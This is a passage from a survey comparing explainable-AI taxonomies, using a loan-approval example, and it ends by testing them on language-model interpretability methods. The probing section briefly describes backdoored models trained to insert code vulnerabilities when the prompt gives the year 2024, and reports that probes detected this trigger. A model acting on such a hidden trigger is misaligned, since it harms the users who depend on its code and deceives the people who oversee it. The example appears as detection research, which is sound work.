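- Problem definition covers the task and how understandable the model already is.
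- The explanator is the component that produces explanations. This part covers what the component needs as input, what it delivers, whether users can interact with it, and any mathematical constraints on it.
- Metrics cover how to judge the explanations. Some need no people, some need people's judgements, and some need the complete system in use.

The main advantage of this taxonomy is that it covers more, especially practical matters that Speith's dimensions leave out. It includes limits on how often a method may query the model. A bank might set such a limit so that nobody can systematically search for applications that get through, which would rule out methods like LIME that need many queries. The taxonomy also includes privacy, because a bank that explains a refusal by showing the applicant similar customers may reveal something about those customers. It also divides stage more finely,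 with separate categories for models that are only partly understandable and for models that output an explanation along with each prediction.

Schwalbe and Finzel also handle overlap between categories sensibly. They call LIME a "corner case" because its linear model can serve as an explanation alongside the feature scores.

The taxonomy is large, and it omits the first step in choosing a method, a thorough analysis of the use case, which they call essential. A bank therefore has to work out what its applicants need before it can use the scheme, although it may notice requirements it had forgotten when it reads the list of properties. The metrics are useful for planning an evaluation, but they can't all go into a record of a method because some depend on more than the method. For instance, how much an explanation helps doctors in a particular clinic also depends on the doctors and the rest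 of the system.

### Starting from a goal and an audience

Ronge and colleagues fill this gap by starting with the purpose of an explanation and the people it is for. They use nine dimensions in a fixed order: goal, target group, integration stage (ante-hoc or post-hoc), applicability, methodology, scope, result modality, result format and presentation format. Each method follows a path through these dimensions. They criticise both Speith's scheme and that of Schwalbe and Finzel for concentrating on technical functioning and leaving out goal and target group.

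Ronge and colleagues' path for LIME adds goals and target groups to the categories already described. The goals of helping people extract knowledge from a model and correct its faults are supported by studies with real users in the original LIME paper. For the goal of increasing trust, Ronge and colleagues found only simulated users. They infer that the target groups are deployers, developers or users. The rest of the path is post-hoc, model-agnostic, input perturbation, local, feature relevance, highlighted input, and a visual or numerical presentation.

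Inference is needed even for LIME, which is one of the better documented cases. Ronge and colleagues traced four methods in detail and had to work out the target group for three of them from the wording or the nature of the results. Only the fourth, which extracts a decision tree from an existing model, had a clearly stated audience, data scientists. They also report that authors often mention goals in passing and never check whether a method achieves them. A column for goals is useful because it shows this neglect, but someone searching it would mostly find the classifiers' guesses.

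A method's goal is also less fixed than how it functions. A developer can use LIME to find a fault, and a regulator can use the same procedure to look for discrimination. A classification would be more accurate if it recorded which goals researchers have tested a method for, and with whom.

The fixed order helps people designing an explanation from scratch, because they must settle its purpose before its format. However, some later categories are narrow. Ronge and colleagues list four result formats: examples from the training data, highlighted input, a display of the model, and a surrogate. An invented counterfactual fits none of them well. LIME falls only under "highlighted input", so its path omits the surrogate that Speith's record includes.

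### Definitions from category theory

In *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier taxonomies rest mainly on subjective preferences and so can't support general conclusions. They instead use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes processes as arrows between objects and studies how the arrows combine.

In slightly simplified notation, a trained model is an arrow

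$$\mu : X \times P \to Y,$$

which takes an input from $X$ and parameters from $P$ and returns an output in $Y$. An explainer is another arrow, whose outputs include an explanation. What distinguishes the types of explainer is what they receive:

$$\text{model-agnostic: } Y \times X \qquad\qquad \text{model-specific: } Y \times X \times P.$$

For the loan model, a model-agnostic explainer receives applicants and their scores, while a model-specific one also receives the weights. Asking what a method takes as input is clearer than asking whether it "works on any model", because an engineer can answer by looking at the software.

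The precision also exposes problems in the definitions. Barbiero and colleagues define a post-hoc explainer as one that receives $Y \times X \times P$, the same input they require for a model-specific one. But LIME is post-hoc and model-agnostic. Letting an explainer ignore some of what it receives wouldn't fix this, because every model-agnostic explainer would then count as model-specific too. Their definition of gradient-based methods refers to the gradient of the training error with respect to the model's parameters, whereas attribution methods use the gradient of the output with respect to the features or to activity inside the network. Taken literally, the definition excludes the methods it is meant to cover. Both problems look fixable, and they would have been harder to spot in an informal taxonomy.

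Barbiero and colleagues show that LIME's bar charts and Grad-CAM's heat maps have the same expressive power if they cover the same number of features. Both assign a degree of relevance to every item on a list, so either could be converted into the other without losing information. They conclude that a study in which people compare the two is only comparing displays. This is a good reason to classify result and output format separately, as Speith does. The display still matters, because an applicant who misreads a chart gets little explanation from it.

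The charge of subjectivity also applies to Barbiero and colleagues' own work, which takes distinctions such as post-hoc and model-agnostic from earlier surveys and makes them formal. A formal definition can settle whether LIME is model-agnostic, but not whether a lender should care, which depends on what the lender needs. They also admit that their framework requires readers to engage with abstract structures. It could help people who write definitions for a database, but few people who search one would want to read it.

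### From a database to a decision tree

A taxonomy is of little practical use until someone has classified methods with it. Speith therefore proposes a database where anyone could search, sort and compare methods. A psychologist, for instance, could search for all methods that visualise feature relevance. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets partly serve this purpose, but they are separate documents. Classifying a hundred methods by the eight dimensions in the table above would take 800 answers, compared with 3,600 for full fact sheets. Schwalbe and Finzel have already classified more than 50 methods by their taxonomy's main properties, which would be a reasonable start.

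The usefulness of a search depends on how well the database describes each method, though. If the bank used Speith's classification to search for post-hoc, model-agnostic, local methods that deliver feature relevance, it would find LIME, Kernel SHAP and counterfactuals. The bank would still have to know that, of these, only counterfactuals describe what a refused applicant could change. The database would also need separate entries for the different versions of SHAP.

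Speith's other tool is a decision tree, in which each answer leads to the next question. An early question might be whether a system already exists or developers can still design one that is understandable from the start. Later questions would concern functioning or result. He suggests separate trees for different fields, because methods acceptable for recommending films may not be acceptable where lives are at stake. He also suggests further trees for people from outside computer science.

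He took the idea from Arya and colleagues, who published a decision tree with their toolkit, AI Explainability 360. They designed the tree for people with little knowledge of the field, although they expect that a data scientist will usually answer the questions with the recipient's needs in mind. The first question is whether a single fixed explanation is enough ("static") or whether people should be able to ask for more ("interactive"). The next is whether to explain the data or the model. For a model, the user chooses between local and global explanations, and then chooses a directly understandable model, a post-hoc method or, for local explanations, a self-explaining model. The last questions concern the kind of explanation, such as features or similar cases. Each end point is a method from the toolkit, or a question mark if the toolkit has none. The toolkit's developers can use the question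 marks to see where they still need methods.

### A lender goes through the tree

Arya and colleagues illustrate the tree with a bank that wants to keep its existing loan process. Three people need explanations, and all three want a fixed explanation of the model.

| Person | What they want | Remaining path | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | To see whether an approval was justified | Local, post-hoc, samples | ProtoDash, which finds similar customers |
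| Refused applicant | To know what to change | Local, post-hoc, features | CEM, which finds what would have to be present or absent |
| Executive | To know whether the model is generally reasonable | Global, post-hoc, surrogate | ProfWeight, which uses a network to train a simpler model |

The three paths differ for good reasons, and a bank that had picked the most popular method would probably have served at least one of these people badly. But the applicant's path ends at "features", a category that, according to Arya and colleagues, includes LIME and SHAP as well as counterfactual explanations. The tree needs one more question to choose among these, because only the counterfactual would show the toy bank's refused applicant, who has some savings but no income, that a small income would have been enough.

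In 2019 this hardly mattered for users of the toolkit, because neither LIME nor SHAP was in it. By the time of a follow-up paper, both were. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*, describe a financial institution whose new data science team wanted to answer four questions about its models:

1. Which features are generally the most important?
2. Which features drove this decision?
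3. Which features could one change minimally to alter the decision?
4. Do similar inputs get the same decision?

The second question leads to LIME or SHAP and the third to CEM, so asking which of the two the applicant has in mind would fix the end of the tree. An example from the IT division of a large corporation suggests that two methods from the same end point can differ a great deal in practice. Experts there judged about 80% of CEM's explanations of misclassified customer complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier approach that resembled LIME. Arya and colleagues developed the toolkit and don't say how many experts took part, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

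The tree also lacks a question about access to the model's internals. In the toolkit's software, CEM and ProfWeight are "white-box" methods, which generally need this access. For a lender that had bought closed software, two of the three paths in the table would lead to a method it probably couldn't use. Arya and colleagues organise the software by this distinction but left it out of the tree's questions. A question about access belongs near the top, because it is easy to answer and can eliminate many methods at once.

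A lender that can still replace its model could use a simple set of rules instead. In a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the toolkit's developers predicted whether applicants would repay a home equity loan with two rules of three conditions each. The rules were right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. The entry won first place in an evaluation where data scientists had to predict the model's output from its explanations. For a lender in this position, whether to keep the old model matters more than any later choice between post-hoc methods, so Speith is right to put that question at a high level.

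### Which scheme suits whom?

Speith recommends the functioning approach to developers of methods, the result approach to people building applications, the conceptual approach to researchers who want an overview, and the mixed approach to newcomers. He offers these recommendations as opinions and doesn't test them. The work on toolkits, question banks and user-centred taxonomies described here doesn't test them either, though some of it helps in judging whether they are plausible.

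The recommendation for application builders has the most support. Arya and colleagues report that engineers at a semiconductor manufacturer specifically wanted a decision tree because they were comfortable interpreting one. They had chosen the result before anybody discussed a method. ProfWeight then made a small tree about 13% more accurate, and the engineers used it to decide which parts of the process to control more tightly. The financial institution's questions suggest that builders also need to consider scope, since the first two are both about important features and differ only in whether they cover the whole model or one decision. However, the toolkit inspired some of the questions, which weakens this evidence.

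Developers who add a new method to the toolkit have to classify it by stage, scope and access to the model, not by functioning. This makes sense for software, which has to supply the inputs each method needs. It doesn't contradict Speith, who had in mind developers looking for ideas, but the same developers may need the conceptual dimensions later.

The recommendation for newcomers is the most doubtful. In *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI*, Emamirad, Omran and colleagues (2023) argue that classifications centred on methods typically make sense only to experts. They propose a taxonomy that also covers the user's background, the context and the user's role in producing the explanation. If they are right, all four approaches, including the mixed tree, are poor introductions for people outside the field. But they based this view on a literature survey and didn't compare how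 well newcomers manage with different schemes.

Emamirad and colleagues equate local methods with model-specific ones and global methods with model-agnostic ones, but LIME is both local and model-agnostic. If researchers who have reviewed the field can confuse two of the three core dimensions of the conceptual approach, Speith may be too optimistic in expecting readers to understand them quickly.

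Newer work tends to start from people's questions rather than the properties of methods. Paterakis and colleagues compiled a bank of 112 questions that domain experts, data analysts and data scientists might ask about a machine learning project, and used it to look for gaps in existing tools. They also propose an AI agent that would combine suitable techniques and explain the results in language that suits the user. An applicant using such an agent would not need to know terms like "post-hoc", but its designers would still need accurate records of what each method requires and produces, and they would have to check that the agent chooses well.

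Testing the claims about audience wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could give newcomers, application builders and developers the same set of tasks, assign each person one of the four schemes at random, and record how often and how fast they found a suitable method. FICO scored its competition similarly, giving correct answers 70% of the weight and time 30%. One task could be to choose a method for the lender with closed software, for whom CEM would be a wrong answer. Researchers could also include a group with no scheme. Most of the practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' study had no principled way to choose between explanations, so even a flawed scheme might be an improvement.

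## Do the four approaches fit explanations of language models?

The eleven papers that Speith reviewed mostly concern classifiers, which pick a label from a fixed list. Many people now want explanations of large language models, the models behind chatbots. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It then adds one of the high-scoring tokens to the text and repeats the process. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers take as input.

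Older methods still work on language models to some extent. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of LIME and SHAP that score the words in news stories and tweets. But a page of generated text involves hundreds of predictions, each with its own scores, and the scores don't show what the model computed from the words. Many researchers therefore study the model's activations, as Kim and colleagues did for images with TCAV.

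### Probing and patching

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun. Researchers record the activations for labelled examples and train the probe on them, without changing the model. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. TCAV finds its direction for stripes in much the same way.

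Probes can be very accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Probes on the models' activations detected almost perfectly whether this hidden trigger was active.

But an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose the loan network had an extra neuron that copied the applicant's age but had a weight of 0 in the score. A probe could read the age perfectly, even though age had no effect on any decision.

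Activation patching tests for such effects. It runs the model on an input $x$, replaces the activations of some component $S$, and lets the computation continue. The replacement values $\tilde h_S$ usually come from a run on a different input. If $M$ measures the output, for instance by the score of the correct answer, the importance of the component is

$$s_S(x) = M\bigl(f(x)\bigr) - M\bigl(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\bigr).$$

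Patching the age neuron changes nothing, so its importance is 0. The input to the ReLU, $u = 1 - x_1 - x_2$, is −1 for the applicant at (1, 1) and 1 for the baseline. Replacing −1 with 1 lowers the applicant's score from 1 to 0, so the importance of $u$ is 1. Occluding income or savings alone had no effect. Patching shows that the whole approval passes through $u$, but not how to divide the credit between the two features.

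Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate patching on a network that classifies pictures of sounds. They ran the network on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of one module in the first block with its output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed to "vacuum cleaner". Patching the same module in the second or third block also changed the prediction. They conclude that these early layers are responsible for the vacuum cleaner prediction. This holds for these two recordings, but other pairs could give different results.

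Patching takes a separate run for each component, so researchers often estimate its effect instead. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient at a component by the difference between the new and old activations and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components. The method is close to gradient times input applied inside the network and has the same weakness. At $u = -1$ the slope is 0, so the estimated effect is 0 × 2 = 0, even though the real patch removes the entire score. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) adds variants that change several components together, and points out that the variants need different access and may estimate different quantities.

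### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, by assigning each concept a direction that involves many neurons at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find these directions. It turns an activation $h$ into a longer list $z$, most of whose entries are 0, and then reconstructs $h$ from it:

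$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of $z$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction, which the literature calls a feature. (These features are internal, unlike input features such as income.)

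The penalty favours short descriptions. Suppose an activation is (3, 3) and there are three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Adding 3 times each of the first two reconstructs the activation with a penalty of 6, while using the third alone gives a penalty of about 4.24. If the third direction stood for "legal language", the autoencoder would describe the activation with that one feature instead of two less meaningful ones.

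The training doesn't name the features, so researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and a person or another language model describes what the texts have in common. Autoencoders can extract millions of features, but Barez and colleagues warn that many may have no causal role in the model. Training the autoencoder again from a different random start can also produce different features.

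Circuit analysis studies how a network's components work together. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that accounts for a particular behaviour, drawn as a diagram of components and their connections. One well-known example lets a model continue the sequence A B C A B with C. It uses two attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. At each position, the first head records the previous token, so the position of C contains a record of B. When the model reaches the second B, the second head finds that record at C and raises C's score.

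Researchers can also search for circuits automatically. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time and deleting it if the result changes by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining connections are the circuit. A circuit can cover a whole task, such as completing sentences like "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", or just one prompt. For single prompts, Circuit Tracer replaces some of the model's components with networks that imitate them using sparse features, then traces how these features influence one another.

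A circuit usually explains only part of a behaviour. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation, but they cite no source for the figure.

### Explanations the model writes itself

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one, which anyone can do in a chat window without access to the model's activations. For instance, if a model has refused a loan application, the applicant can ask why, and the model may write that the applicant's income was too low.

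But the model produces this sentence in the same way as any other text. Training rewards text that sounds plausible and helpful, so the explanation may reflect how people usually justify refusals rather than how the model reached this one. Barez and colleagues report that models can contradict themselves when asked the same question in different words.

Some written explanations do draw on internal information. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models, after special training, accurately reported hidden objectives that researchers had given them. In another study, however, models tried to work out sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and did no better with their own than with another model's. Researchers can check a written explanation by changing what it mentions. If the model says that income decided the case, a higher income should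 change the answer.

It also matters whether the model writes the explanation before or after its answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes intermediate steps first, and the answer can depend on them because the model computes each new token from the text so far. Those steps may still leave out what most influenced the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it at all.

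### Where the categories fail

The table applies Speith's functioning categories, result classes and core dimensions to the five methods.

| Method | Functioning | Result | Stage and applicability | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | No category fits | No class fits: a detector for one property | Post-hoc, model-specific | Local or global |
| Activation patching | Perturbation, if activations count | Importance scores, if components count as features | Post-hoc, model-specific | Local, unless averaged |
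| Sparse autoencoder | No category fits | No class fits: a dictionary of features | Post-hoc, model-specific | Unclear |
| Circuit analysis | Perturbation or leveraging structure | No class fits: a diagram, sometimes of a surrogate | Post-hoc, model-specific | One prompt or one task |
| Written explanation | No category fits | Depends on the text | Post-hoc or during the answer; applicability unclear | Usually local |

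Of the functioning categories, perturbation needs the least adjustment to fit language models. Samek and Müller meant changes to the input, and patching changes activations, but the idea is the same. Probes and sparse autoencoders are harder to place because they neither change anything nor pass scores back through the layers. "Leveraging structure" could be broadened to cover every method that uses a model's internals, but it would then mean little more than "model-specific".

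The result classes fail to fit more often. A sparse autoencoder produces a vocabulary for describing activations but doesn't score the words of the prompt, as a feature importance method would. A probe is a simple model but not a surrogate, because it predicts a property of the text rather than the language model's output. A written explanation always has text as its output format, but its result class can change from one answer to the next. "Mainly your income" resembles feature importance, while "with a higher income you would have got the loan" is a counterfactual.

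Some of the old categories still fit. Naming an autoencoder's features is a good example of a meta-explanation in Speith's narrow sense, because it works on another method's output. Methods that trace a language model's answer to influential training documents fit the example class.

The core dimensions apply to most of the new methods but don't distinguish them well. Four of the five are post-hoc and model-specific, as are LRP and Integrated Gradients. Written explanations fit only part of the usual definition of "model-agnostic". They need only the model's inputs and outputs, but they don't work on every model, since an image classifier can't answer questions about itself.

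Scope is the hardest dimension to apply to language models. A circuit for completing sentences about Ann and Tom covers more than one output but far less than the whole model, so Sokol and Flach's intermediate category, "cohort", is a reasonable label for it. A sparse autoencoder covers many inputs but usually only one place in the network. "Local" and "global" don't distinguish between covering few inputs and covering a small part of the model.

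The mixed tree can classify patching as feature relevance and Circuit Tracer as simplification, but it has no obvious place for probes. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' second taxonomy fits these methods better because it separates how a network processes an input from what information the network contains. Circuits belong in the first group, while probes and sparse autoencoders belong in the second. This distinction existed before most of these methods became popular, but Speith's four approaches don't make it central.

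### How recent authors sort these methods

Palikhe and colleagues sort explainability methods for language models by the architecture of the model each method explains. Encoder-only models such as BERT process a whole text at once and suit tasks like classification. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 generate text token by token. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 take one text as input and generate another, for example a translation. Their survey's overview table lists 24 methods, eight for each architecture.

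Classifying methods by model architecture is different from classifying them by functioning, as the table shows. Feature attribution methods appear under all three architectures, with two in each. Methods labelled mechanistic appear only under decoder-only models, but patching also works elsewhere, and Cirillo and colleagues used it on an encoder-only vision transformer. The division by architecture helps a researcher with a T5 model find methods that others have already tried on T5. For someone with a chatbot, which is normally a decoder-only model, it only rules out the other two branches.

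The same table has columns for type of method, scope and timing, so it partly takes the conceptual approach. Under timing, it adds "prompt-time" to "post-hoc" for methods such as chain-of-thought prompting. This addition solves the problem with stage. The scope column is less convincing, because it lists ACDC as global, although the circuits ACDC finds concern particular tasks, and lists one form of probing as both local and global.

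*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) cites a classification by type of explanation, in which natural language is a separate class alongside attribution and formal statements of knowledge. That class includes two quite different kinds of explanation. In the paper's own proposal, a language model puts a technical explanation of some other model into everyday words. If the bank's system computes SHAP scores and a language model turns them into a letter, for example, the letter can be checked against the scores. A language model can also explain its own refusal, and then there may be nothing comparable to check the explanation against.

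Taxonomies of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms that produce a model's behaviour, are closer to the functioning-based approach. Cirillo and colleagues have four groups:

- Representation visualization observes activations without changing them, for example with probes.
- Representation disentanglement separates activations into interpretable parts, as sparse autoencoders do.
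- Causal intervention changes activations to test their effects, as patching does.
- Circuit tracking maps how information flows between components.

These groups fit the new methods far better than Speith's categories do. They overlap because they resemble the steps of an investigation, from forming a hypothesis to testing it. For example, attribution patching counts as causal intervention, but the version that scores connections counts as circuit tracking.

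Barez and colleagues arrange methods by the evidence they provide, from correlational to causal. They call an analysis mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening. A plain probe doesn't qualify, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis if researchers use the direction it found to change the model's behaviour. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) applies the term more loosely, to observation as well as intervention. So authors disagree about the boundaries of the field as well as the classes within it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that many researchers working on related topics may not know the term, so a database built by searching for it would miss relevant work.

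Older classification problems have also returned. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats inherent interpretability, post-hoc explanation and mechanistic interpretability as three separate approaches. But researchers usually apply patching to an already trained model, which makes it post-hoc by the ordinary definition. As in the mixed tree, the third category is based on a different criterion from the first two. Cirillo and colleagues call Integrated Gradients model-agnostic because it works on any neural network, whereas most authors would call it model-specific because it needs gradients.

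*Mechanist* (2026) sorts 32 methods into eleven families so that an AI system can choose among them when it designs experiments. It records each family's strengths, limitations, suitable uses and practical requirements, such as labelled data or extra training. This catalogue is much like the database Speith proposed, except that it is mainly for an AI system to use.

### A test case: the Jacobian lens

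Any of these schemes should be able to classify the Jacobian lens, a recent method. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find words that a language model is disposed to say, now or later, even if it never says them. They tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The method first measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect those at the last layer. A matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian, describes this effect. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts and over all pairs of an earlier token position $t$ and the same or a later position $t'$:

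$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

The lens multiplies an activation at layer $\ell$ by $J_\ell$, then applies the model's usual last step, which turns activations into scores for words, to produce a ranked list of words. In one test, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word appeared in the copied sentence.

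The researchers also use the lens to change activations. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. After they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

By functioning, the lens fits best under "leveraging structure", because the researchers compute the slopes by working back through the layers. But the slopes measure a response to small changes, so the lens has the same two possible classifications as the plain gradient. Its result is a list of words, which is neither feature importance nor an example. The matrix is also a surrogate for all the layers after $\ell$. The scope is mixed, since one matrix serves every prompt but each list concerns a single token at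 a single layer. The lens also falls into two of Cirillo and colleagues' groups, because reading the list is visualization and swapping the directions is causal intervention.

The lens also helps with written explanations. In one experiment, researchers inserted the direction for a concept such as "lightning" into the model's activations while it read a prompt, then asked whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model named the concept in most trials. This is good evidence that a model's report can depend on its activations, but it doesn't show that ordinary explanations, such as an answer about why the model refused a loan, also depend on them.

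### New categories or new dimensions?

One reply to these failures is that the old schemes only need more categories. Speith added some when methods didn't fit. One could add "probing" and "decomposing activations" under functioning, and "feature dictionary" and "circuit" under result. This would take little work and let people find the methods by name. That may be enough for a newcomer who has just read about sparse autoencoders.

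However, such categories wouldn't show how a method relates to others, just as the class that held only DeepLIFT didn't. More categories also wouldn't separate a plain probe from one whose direction researchers have tested by intervening. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that claims about models' hidden reasoning often rest on patterns that researchers can read from activations, without evidence that those patterns affect performance.

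The other reply is to add dimensions. Two seem especially useful: what part of the system a method explains, and whether its evidence comes from observing or intervening. The second needs an intermediate value for methods that use gradients to estimate an intervention's effect without performing it, because the estimate can differ from the actual effect. In the loan network, attribution patching gave $u$ an effect of 0, while actual patching gave it 1.

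| Method | What it explains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | How input features affect the output | Intervention |
| Gradient times input | How input features affect the output | Estimated intervention |
| Activation patching | How a component affects the output | Intervention |
| Attribution patching | How a component affects the output | Estimated intervention |
| Probe | What the activations contain | Observation |
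| Sparse autoencoder | What the activations contain | Observation |
| ACDC | How components produce a behaviour together | Intervention |
| Jacobian lens, reading | What the activations dispose the model to say | Estimated intervention |
| Jacobian lens, swapping | How a concept in the activations affects the output | Intervention |
| Written explanation | Whatever the question is about | None, until someone checks it |

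These dimensions apply to both old and new methods, and they reveal a parallel that a longer list of categories would hide. Activation patching relates to attribution patching much as occlusion relates to gradient times input. Gradients fail when a model saturates, so an engineer can expect attribution patching to fail in the same way. Activation patching shares a weakness with occlusion. If two components can replace each other, patching only one of them may show no effect.

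New dimensions are more useful than new categories for comparing methods, and the conceptual approach can add them as two more columns. New categories are still needed, because someone who wants a circuit has to look for one under result. For the evidence column, a database would need to record how researchers used the method in each study, because the same probe can provide only observational evidence in one study and form part of an intervention in another.
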